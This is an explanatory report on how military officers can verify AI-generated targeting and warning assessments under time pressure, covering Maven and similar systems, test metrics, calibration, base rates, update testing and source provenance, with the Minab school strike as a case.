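# Checking AI-Generated Military Assessments Under Time Pressure

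## AI assessments and the time available to check them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects, warn of attacks, predict what an enemy will do and rank possible plans. An AI assessment is any statement about the military situation that an AI system has produced, wholly or in part. Verification means finding out whether an assessment is correct before acting on it. An officer may mistakenly accept a false assessment or reject a true one. The laws of war require commanders to verify targets as far as feasible, and the time they have to do so ranges from days to seconds.

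Most AI assessments reach an officer through a decision support system, which is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations that a person can accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once switched on. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support. They object that such software shapes a decision before the person making it has seen anything.

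*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support to the 1970s, when the early systems relied on intricate decision trees. Machine learning replaced much of the work of writing rules by hand with training on data. For example, developers show a model many labelled pictures of tanks, and the model learns the patterns that go with the label. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, added the ability to draft reports and answers in ordinary language. A reviewer can check a handwritten rule by reading it and seeing whether it fits the case, but a trained model seldom contains rules that anyone could read.

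### From sensor to commander

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case that covers most of the chain. Intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual military movement. The system returns a ranked list in which each entry has a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of harm to nearby civilians and their property.

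A satellite camera records pixels and a receiver records a radio signal, but neither makes an assessment. A computer-vision model adds the interpretation "enemy vehicles" when it matches shapes in the image to examples in its training data. The software can compare sources, for instance to check whether the intercepted signal and the image point to the same patch of woodland, but it can use only the data that people and sensors have supplied.

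Intelligence analysts work closest to the evidence. They can open the image itself, compare it with an older one and read the intercept instead of its summary. Catching what the software failed to flag is harder, because analysts must also search the unflagged images. Armies bought the software because they had too many images to search by hand.

A targeting analyst then picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst sees aircraft, munitions and predicted effects, and can check whether the aircraft is where the system places it and whether the weapon suits the target. The targeting analyst usually accepts from the intelligence analyst that the vehicles are hostile. In the imagined case, the target then prepares to move, so the targeting analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The only available munition has a larger blast radius, and the system produces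 a new collateral damage estimate.

The military lawyer reads that estimate and the target's supposed military use, and can judge whether the strike would be lawful if the stated facts are right. The commander sees the least raw material but has the most power, and can order another look, wait, refuse, or accept a greater risk to civilians so that the target does not escape. Four people may therefore approve a strike when only one has looked at the picture. An out-of-date record can get past all four, as seems to have happened before a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, according to the former officials Albergotti interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

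### Four kinds of assessment

How far people can check an assessment depends on the kind of claim it is. An identification is a claim about the present, such as that a building is a barracks or an aircraft is a fighter. People can check it against a new photograph, drone footage or a report from someone on the ground. Camouflage or distance may prevent them from observing the fact they need, but that fact exists at the time of the decision.

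A warning is a claim that an attack is under way or about to start. When missiles are in the air, a reviewer can check the claim against a second radar. When the warning concerns preparations, a reviewer can check only the preparations, because the attack is still a prediction. Some warnings come from rules that the users wrote. Wood and colleagues cite MetaConstellation, a platform that the software company Palantir says alerts operators when conditions they defined in advance occur. A reviewer of such an alert has to ask whether the condition occurred and whether it means an attack.

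A forecast of enemy intent can't be checked against a present fact, because the enemy commander may not have decided yet, or may change course on seeing what the other side does. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions that follow from physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. A prediction of where a missile will land is of the first kind. In CSET's view, no system can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do. A reviewer can still examine the evidence behind a forecast and ask what else would explain that evidence.

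A recommended priority or plan combines measurable facts, such as fuel, distance and blast radius, with a forecast of the enemy's response and a value judgement. Observation cannot settle whether a radar station matters more than a missile battery, because that depends on what the commander wants to achieve.

One line on a screen often combines several of these claims. For example, an entry might read "concealed vehicles, about to move, top priority". A new photograph could show whether the vehicles are there, but not whether they are about to move or should be struck first. A reviewer who uses it to confirm the vehicles has checked only one of the entry's three claims.

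### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main AI-assisted platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video for militants' hideouts (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system's work in the Iran campaign at a company conference in March 2026. He said Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

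The software first flags objects of interest in images and counts vehicles or people. Human analysts still review and validate those labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Accounts differ on how much language models do inside Maven. Albergotti reports that they scan and summarise documents but are not yet capable of making targeting decisions. Klare, however, reports that after Maven added Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. Both accounts could be true if Claude wrote the summaries and other software did the ranking. When the Congressional Research Service (2026) examined the matter in March, the Pentagon had not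 publicly described the full range of uses. The difference matters to a reviewer because a faulty summary may omit or invent a fact, while a faulty image label puts a real object in the wrong class.

Maven has since stopped using Claude. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected the terms and designated the company a supply chain risk. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that all Maven work had moved to other suppliers months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. He did not compare the models' accuracy.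 An appeals court upheld the blacklisting later that month, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Use of Maven has since grown. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). By March, every US combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a function, already had the system (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). That month the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable funding, by the end of September. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).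 Officers therefore have fewer systems to compare for disagreements.

Other armed forces have comparable software. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin list Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants, and Ukraine's Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, which gather battlefield sensor data and make recommendations from it. They think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review a Lavender target were probably wrong, citing one later press report. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Poland has signed a contract for the system, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

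### From days to seconds

Reviewers have the most time to check planned targets. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps target lists that go back decades, and military lawyers examine them. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, former officials told Albergotti. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of older and newer satellite images.

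The movements of a fleeting target, such as a missile launcher on a truck, set the deadline for review. The reviewer may have hours or a few minutes, and often does not know which. Software shortens the work that comes before the review. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes of hours or days into seconds while humans keep the final decision. A staff can use the time saved to check assessments or to strike more targets.

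Air defence crews have minutes or less to act. A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the water can first detect a sea-skimming missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later, and the crew needs part of that time to fire. Crews can also make mistakes when they have more time. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it had taken off. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

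Warning of a nuclear missile attack allows somewhat more time. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may arrive in 10 to 15 minutes or less. Detecting the launch, transmitting the warning and briefing leaders take up part of that time, and the rest has to cover both checking the assessment and deciding what to do.

### The first day of the Iran campaign

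The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to Defense One (2026). If *n* people work in parallel for a period *T*, and each of *N* targets needs one reviewer, the average time available per target is *nT/N*. For 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one reviewer working without rest would have about 86 seconds per target, and twenty would have about 29 minutes for each.

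The number 20 is illustrative and no record of Central Command's staffing. It comes from an earlier demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in which a team of 20 with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco relate. Small changes in the assumptions move the result a good deal:

| Assumption | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one queue | 86 seconds |
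| The same, 20 reviewers without rest | 29 minutes |
| The same, 20 reviewers in three eight-hour shifts | 10 minutes |
| The same, 20 without rest, two of them on every target | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 targets over the 48 hours before the strikes, 20 without rest | 58 minutes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days, 20 without rest | 84 minutes |

The last row uses the total of more than 13,000 targets by 6 April from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). An average also doesn't show how unevenly targets arrive. If a hundred come up within one hour, each of the 20 reviewers has 12 minutes per target, even if the night was quiet.

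None of these figures shows how long anyone looked at a target in Iran. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the opening strikes followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". Much of the checking could therefore have happened long before the first day. The pressure may have been greater in the following weeks, when the daily number was lower but more of the targets were probably new.

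### Before, during and after the decision

Advance checking is well suited to fixed targets. Analysts can establish months ahead what a building is, and engineers can test the software on known cases. CSET recommends that units certify their systems and operators regularly. At the moment of decision, the reviewer of a fixed target then only has to check whether anything has changed since the last look. For a moving launcher, or an intention that the enemy has not yet formed, advance work can establish how reliable the system tends to be, but reviewers have to check the specific claim at the time of the decision.

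Before the order to strike, reviewers can compare the assessment with a new image, ask for a second source or delay the strike. Checking can continue after the order, because a crew can often still abort the strike before it releases the weapon.

Checks after a strike come too late for that target, but they can correct the database and add to the system's accuracy record. CSET wants units to document AI failures and user mistakes the way the services already report mishaps. In a fast campaign, these later checks overlap with the next round of decisions. Maven can turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes, so an undetected error in a damage report may send aircraft back to a destroyed site or take a working missile battery off the list.

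## Test records and confidence scores

Long before a system flags a particular building or vehicle, a commander can find out how often it has been right in tests. When an alert leaves two minutes to decide, that record may be the only check the commander has time for. It applies to the new case only if testers tried the system on similar targets in similar conditions.

### What a test counts

Testers usually hold back some labelled images from training, run the finished model on them and compare its answers with the labels to calculate several rates. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the model flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A model that flagged every truck in a province would have a perfect detection rate for truck-mounted missile launchers but very low precision, so an "accuracy"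 figure means little until the tester says which rate it is.

A model's test score also depends on whether testers count frames or objects. The first Maven algorithms that the Pentagon sent to Somalia judged each still frame of a video separately. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, says that the algorithms' markings flickered on and off and that analysts soon stopped using them. If a truck stays in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, a model that finds it in 210 of the 300 frames scores 70 per cent when testers count frames and 100 per cent when they count trucks.

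The labels contain errors. Maven's managers first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label images, and some of them got fed up and scrawled expletives on the images, Manson said in an interview with The Wire China. If one test label in twenty is wrong, a flawless model scores only 95 per cent. The managers also had no figure for how well people did the same job, so they struggled to judge whether a score was good.

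*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, describes an analyst who spotted a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, while Maven, later given the same video, took less than a second. Because the staff already knew the man was there, the replay measured speed but did not show how often Maven would have marked a rock or a bush as a person.

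### Published accuracy figures

Most publicly available figures for Maven come from Manson's reporting and describe earlier versions of the system. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes the oldest of these figures from Manson's book.

| Setting | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, first deployment | More than half of detections wrong | Precision | Kraus |
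| Afghanistan | 70 per cent | "Success rate", undefined | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30 per cent or lower | "Accuracy", undefined | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30 per cent | "Detection scores", undefined | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten false detections per square kilometre | False alarms by area | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60 per cent, against 84 for human analysts | Objects identified correctly | Bloomberg |

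These rows count different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other. The figure by area is the most useful for planning a search. A sweep of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 real vehicles and the system found them all, fewer than 5 per cent of its flags would be correct. A tool with poor precision can still be useful. During a live raid in Somalia, the software picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen.

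Recent figures are scarcer. CSIS gives Maven's gains in speed and staffing but no accuracy rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's computer-vision models, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that they work "with high accuracy". Manson is less positive about the newer work on ships. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its staff later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. She told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

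### Results by terrain, weather and target type

Performance collapsed between Afghanistan and the Philippines because the background changed. A model learns whatever separates the target from its surroundings in the training images, so what it learns depends on those surroundings. People in the Afghan footage stood out against dusty yellow ground, while in the Philippines they walked in front of green jungle. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in models that look for flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work on Russian or German towns, whose streets and roofs look different. The paper adds that operators can sometimes, but not always, see performance getting worse.

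An overall score hides such drops. On a test of 900 desert images and 100 snow images, a model that gets 95 per cent of the desert images and 45 per cent of the snow images right scores 90 per cent overall. A commander heading into winter needs the snow score, so testers have to report each condition separately.

Dividing test results by condition leaves few cases in each group. Four kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and ten target types make 200 combinations, so 1,000 images provide an average of five for each. If the model gets all five right, its true accuracy in that combination could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Even with 90 correct answers out of 100, true accuracy could range from roughly 83 to 94 per cent. Neighbouring frames from one video add almost no information, because a model that fails on one will probably fail on the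 next.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) criticises the Pentagon's habit of grading new technology on a nine-step readiness scale designed mainly for hardware. A prototype reaches level 7 on that scale by working in an operational environment. A radio that works there will usually work next month as well, but an image model may pass on a clear day and fail in fog. Browne and Bailey therefore expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases.

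Tests can't include conditions that the enemy has not created yet. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, points out that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian tanks. Such fine distinctions go out of date as the enemy modifies equipment and practises deception. For targeting, she wants validation across sensors, conditions and time.

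Testers of language models first have to decide which tasks to test. Probasco and colleagues describe products advertised as all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, look up facts, generate plans and send commands to drones. A good record at summarising documents is no evidence that a product does these other tasks well. Users who don't know which tasks the testers covered will probably drift into using the product for untested ones.

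### Confidence scores and calibration

Most models attach a confidence score to each answer, such as "launcher, 0.9". A model is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so about 80 per cent of the assessments it scores at 0.8 are correct. Many models are overconfident, and a reviewer can't tell from a high score alone whether a model is one of them.

The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the assessments into groups by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that turned out to be true:

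ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *n* is the total number of assessments, *nₘ* the number in group *m*, *accₘ* the share of that group that was correct, and *confₘ* its average stated confidence. Suppose a system makes 1,000 identifications:

- It gives 500 of them an average confidence of 95 per cent, and 90 per cent are right.
- It gives 300 an average of 80 per cent, and 66 per cent are right.
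- It gives 200 an average of 60 per cent, and 55 per cent are right.

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.077, so stated confidence is off by 7.7 percentage points on average.

A system with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still give misleading scores in some conditions. Suppose that it gives 300 objects a score of 80 per cent, 200 of them in desert and 100 in snow. If it is right about 95 per cent of the desert objects and 50 per cent of the snow objects, it is right about 80 per cent of the whole group. The group therefore adds nothing to the ECE, even though the score is far too high for the objects in snow. A useless system can also be perfectly calibrated. If 2 per cent of vehicles are launchers, a program that gives every vehicle a 2 per cent chance of being a launcher has an ECE of zero but can't tell launchers from other vehicles.

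Chatbots can state a confidence too, but that is generated text like the rest of the answer. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and several chatbots to predict their scores on five kinds of task and to estimate them again afterwards. Overall, the chatbots matched confidence to accuracy about as well as the people did, or slightly better, and both tended to be overconfident. After a bad result, people usually moved their estimates towards their real score, but Google's Gemini did the opposite in a test with 20 hand-drawn sketches. It predicted about ten correct answers, got fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the study's numbers don't apply to the chatbots now in Maven, but a unit could run the same before-and-after test on any model in an afternoon.

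Pierson finds little military doctrine on how to handle confidence scores. A unit that adopts a system has to work out for itself what a displayed "90 per cent" refers to. How people respond to such labels is a separate problem.

### Answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a method that replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the truth. It works with any model that gives each label a probability. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the simplest version has four steps:

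1. Testers collect labelled images that the model has not trained on, for example 99 of them.
2. For each image they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A confident correct answer gets a score near 0.
3. They sort the 99 scores from low to high and take the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new image, the system returns every label whose error score would be at or below the threshold.

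If the threshold is 0.85, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a vehicle with probabilities of 0.55 for T-72, 0.30 for T-90 and 0.10 for an infantry fighting vehicle, it returns "T-72 or T-90". An analyst can see at once that the image is not enough to tell which tank it is.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 test images, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 90 is at least 90 per cent. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model returns long lists.

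The method assumes that new images are like the test images, and on a battlefield that is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the 99 test images came from the desert and the unit moves into snow, where the model gives the true label lower probabilities. If 40 per cent of the snow images have error scores above 0.85, the set will contain the true label only 60 per cent of the time, while the screen still shows 90 per cent. Statisticians can correct for a known change, such as snow becoming ten times more common, by giving the snowy test images more weight. They can't do this when the test set has no snowy images, or when the enemy has built a new kind of decoy.

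The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 90 per cent of the test images show tanks and the rest show ambulances, the method can reach 90 per cent by being right about every tank and wrong about every ambulance. Testers can set a separate threshold for each type, but then they need enough images of each.

### How likely an alert is to be true

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate is the chance that a particular alert is true. That chance also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among the objects examined. With detection rate *d*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, true alerts make up a share *d* × *b* of all cases, and false alerts make up *f* × (1 − *b*). Bayes' rule divides the true alerts by all alerts:

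P(target | alert) = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 2 per cent, or 200, are missile launchers. It detects 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. It flags 180 launchers and 490 harmless vehicles. Of the 670 alerts, 180 are true, which is about 27 per cent. The same system with the same error rates does far better where launchers are common:

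| Base rate | Chance that an alert is true | Chance that an unflagged vehicle is a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 27 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 67 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 95 per cent | 10 per cent |

The last column matters for the opposite error, which is assuming that an unflagged truck is not a launcher. In a vehicle park where half the trucks are launchers, one in ten unflagged trucks is a launcher, so the lack of an alert is not a good reason to drive past.

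When targets are rare, a lower false alarm rate improves the reliability of alerts much more than a higher detection rate does. If 2 per cent of scanned objects are targets, a system that detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other objects gives alerts that are correct 27 per cent of the time. Raising detection to 99 per cent increases that figure to 29 per cent, while cutting false alarms to 1 per cent increases it to 65 per cent. An officer comparing two systems for a wide-area search should first ask how often each one flags harmless objects.

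A well-calibrated confidence score can also become wrong when the base rate changes, even if the images do not. Suppose developers test the system above on equal numbers of launchers and ordinary trucks. Its alerts are then correct 95 per cent of the time, so a score of 95 per cent is accurate. In a province where one truck in fifty is a launcher, the score for the same alert should be 27 per cent.

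Analysts have to estimate the base rate, and the estimate is often rough. They can count how many of the vehicles they recently inspected in similar places were launchers. If they can say only that the base rate lies between 1 and 5 per cent, the chance that an alert is true lies between 15 and 49 per cent, and they should report that range. A second source would change the figure again, provided its errors have different causes from the first's. Whether 27 per cent is enough to send a drone for another look, or to do anything more, depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

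Planners sometimes rely on base rates without using the term. In the conversation *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson relays an argument she had heard about a war at sea. The argument was that once commercial and civilian boats have had time to leave a marked area, everything still there is essentially the enemy's, so algorithms that can barely tell one ship from another would be good enough. This reasoning is sound if no civilians remain. If a fishing fleet stays behind, enemy vessels make up a smaller share of those in the area. With this lower base rate, most alerts may be false, and the algorithm's test record would not show it.

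### Measuring accuracy in use

Test records made before deployment go out of date, so units have to keep measuring performance. For each assessment, they need to log the input, the score, the conditions, the operator's decision, what later turned out to be true and the exact version of the model. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's staff narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine. One algorithm's results may be a poor guide to another's. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve logs and readable traces of a system's reasoning, so that people can explain and audit its outputs.

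The hardest part of a test record to fill in is what later turned out to be true. Software can enter the operator's decision instead, but accepting an assessment doesn't prove it correct. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." If developers count those clicks as correct answers, the measured accuracy rises as operators rush. If they also retrain the model on those clicks, they train it on its own mistakes.

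Sampled audits avoid this. An auditor who has not seen the system's answer re-examines a random selection of cases. For the 670 alerts in the example above, a sample of 100 would contain about 27 true alerts, which would put the overall share of true alerts between roughly 19 and 36 per cent. Missed targets take much more work to find. The system left 9,330 vehicles unflagged, of which 20 were launchers, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one launcher. Auditors can save work by taking more cases from just below the alert threshold, where misses are more likely, or by adding images of known launchers to the stream and counting how many the system flags.

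Damage assessment after a strike provides another measurement, but often of whether the weapon hit the target, not whether the target was correctly identified. An image of a crater can show that the weapon hit a building, but not that the building was a barracks. Software may fail even to confirm the damage. The Wire China reports that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine could not distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they could not be used to tell destroyed tanks from working ones.

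A model's test record can also become circular when the same system is used to choose a target and assess the strike. One Maven interface lets a user pick a detected target, order the strike and watch its effects. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that when commanders see results through the same data systems that informed the decision, they infer outcomes instead of observing them. Suppose a model mistakes water trucks for launchers. After the strike, it compares two images, finds that the "launcher" is gone and reports a success, so the error improves its record. Catching such errors requires evidence that the model did not produce, such as a report from the ground, wreckage or a survivor's account.

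Such evidence may not reach the record even when it exists. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, an olive-press worker called Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Because Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, the case would count as a success in a log that scores only detections, whoever was inside. Scoring the decision to attack would also require establishing who the men were.

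Outsiders can't calculate Maven's error rate because the number of strikes it aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified. Shabibi's analysis of its early use in Somalia found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the software had reduced it. That is a fair answer to officials who said Maven would save lives, but it doesn't establish an error rate, because civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes commanders order and where.

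### Testing every update

An update can make earlier test results unreliable. A model retrained on snow may lose some of its skill in the desert, and a system that was ready when the unit received it can become unready later, as Browne and Bailey warn. The cautious rule is to test every new version as thoroughly as the first. In 2026 Maven's users moved from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok, and whatever testers had learned about Claude's mistakes was of little use in predicting those of the new models.

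The objection to slow testing is that it also leads to deaths, and Ukraine is the strongest example. When the Russian invasion began, Maven's algorithms failed on snow and on tanks. American staff gathered new satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, using pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and the detection scores recovered. If each version had needed months of approval, analysts would have spent the opening of the war with software that found between a tenth and a third of what it should have.

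Pierson builds her proposal on this kind of case. She argues that the usual approval process freezes a model when someone signs for it, which guarantees that it will go out of date. She wants officials to approve retraining, updating and performance monitoring along with the model, so that new versions don't need new approval. She also complains that agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts. Her plan still depends on testing, since she wants permanent facilities that validate models across sensors, using plenty of negative examples (images without the target).

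US policy now strongly favours deploying military AI quickly. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). The strategy makes the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases, and it lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows delivery. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. But Congress's defence authorisation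 act for 2026 provides for a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before the framework is ready.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly when the system learns or when forces use it in a new context. On paper, a move from desert to snow therefore requires a new test even if the software hasn't changed. In November 2024 the ministry turned its principles into binding instructions in a directive called JSP 936.

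How much speed and testing conflict depends on the task. Running a new image model on 5,000 stored pictures takes hours, so a unit could check every update for lost skills overnight. Collecting and labelling pictures from a new front takes longer, but it delays training as much as testing. Testing language models takes more human labour. If an expert needs ten minutes to check one summary against its source, 2,000 summaries take about 333 hours, or two weeks for a team of four or five. That fits within the Pentagon's 30 days if the team exists and nobody has waived the checks as an obstacle.

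Asked whether the US military is adopting AI too fast or too slowly, Manson said both can be true. She added that the new push requires testing, but that the public needs examples of what the testing looks like from inside. A commander can avoid some of the dilemma by releasing an update in stages. At first, the new version runs alongside the old one and staff compare the two on the same images, but nobody acts on the new version's output. If it does better in snow and worse in the desert, northern units can switch while the others keep the old version. The acceptable error rate can also differ by use. Browne and Bailey ask whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable in a system that controls a lethal weapon or only in one that makes recommendations. Units that use the system only for recommendations could get an update weeks before those that use it to control weapons.

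## Tracing an assessment to its sources

A model that did very well in testing can still give a wrong answer if someone gives it an old photograph. An assessment's provenance is the record of which sources it used, how old they are, and what people or software did to them. Reviewers trace provenance by working backwards from the assessment to what a camera, receiver or person originally observed. They need access to the sources to do this, but they don't need to know how the model works.

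The age of a source is easy to miss because one target entry can carry several dates. Suppose a satellite photographs a building in 2013, an analyst enters it in a database in 2014, a colleague corrects a spelling in 2021 and software puts it on a map this morning. All four dates are accurate, but nobody has looked at the building since 2013.

### From the screen to the original observation

A full check has five steps:

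1. Open the underlying record. The reviewer goes from the symbol on the map to the database entry behind it. This takes seconds if the software links the two, and perhaps hours if another agency holds the entry and the reviewer has no account there.
2. Find the original observation. An entry may cite a report that cites an earlier report. The reviewer follows the chain until it reaches an image, an intercept or a witness. A short chain takes minutes. If the original is classified above the reviewer's clearance, someone else has to look.
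3. Read the date of that observation, which takes seconds.
4. Look for contrary entries. The reviewer searches for the same coordinates in other intelligence databases, on public maps and on the internet. Each search takes a few minutes, but reviewers can search only the databases that they know about and can open.
5. Compare the original with current imagery. This takes minutes if a recent image is on file. Otherwise a satellite or drone has to take one, which may take hours, or longer under cloud.

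These times are rough estimates. If every link works, a practised reviewer might finish in 20 minutes, which is most of the 29 minutes per target that a team of 20 would have had on the first day of the Iran campaign.

A reviewer with less time can read the date first and go straight to a current image. If the image is clear, it may settle an identification without any history. The history matters more when the image is ambiguous, since a barracks and a school can both be long, low buildings around a yard.

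A record's age is a reason to check it again, but an old record may still be right. A runway photographed in 2013 is probably still a runway, and an officer who rejects every old record will throw out many correct assessments.

### The strike on the school in Minab

US and Israeli air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 am local time on Saturday, 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. According to Amnesty International, the provincial governor said that Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was struck an hour later. About 260 pupils were there, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Within two weeks, US military investigators concluded that the weapon was a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

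Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. The conflict research group Airwars identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Airwars puts the total at 157 to 168 dead and 95 to 111 injured. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore for CNN. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, according to Reuters (2026). Airwars' count is the easiest for outsiders to check because the group has published the names and ages behind it.

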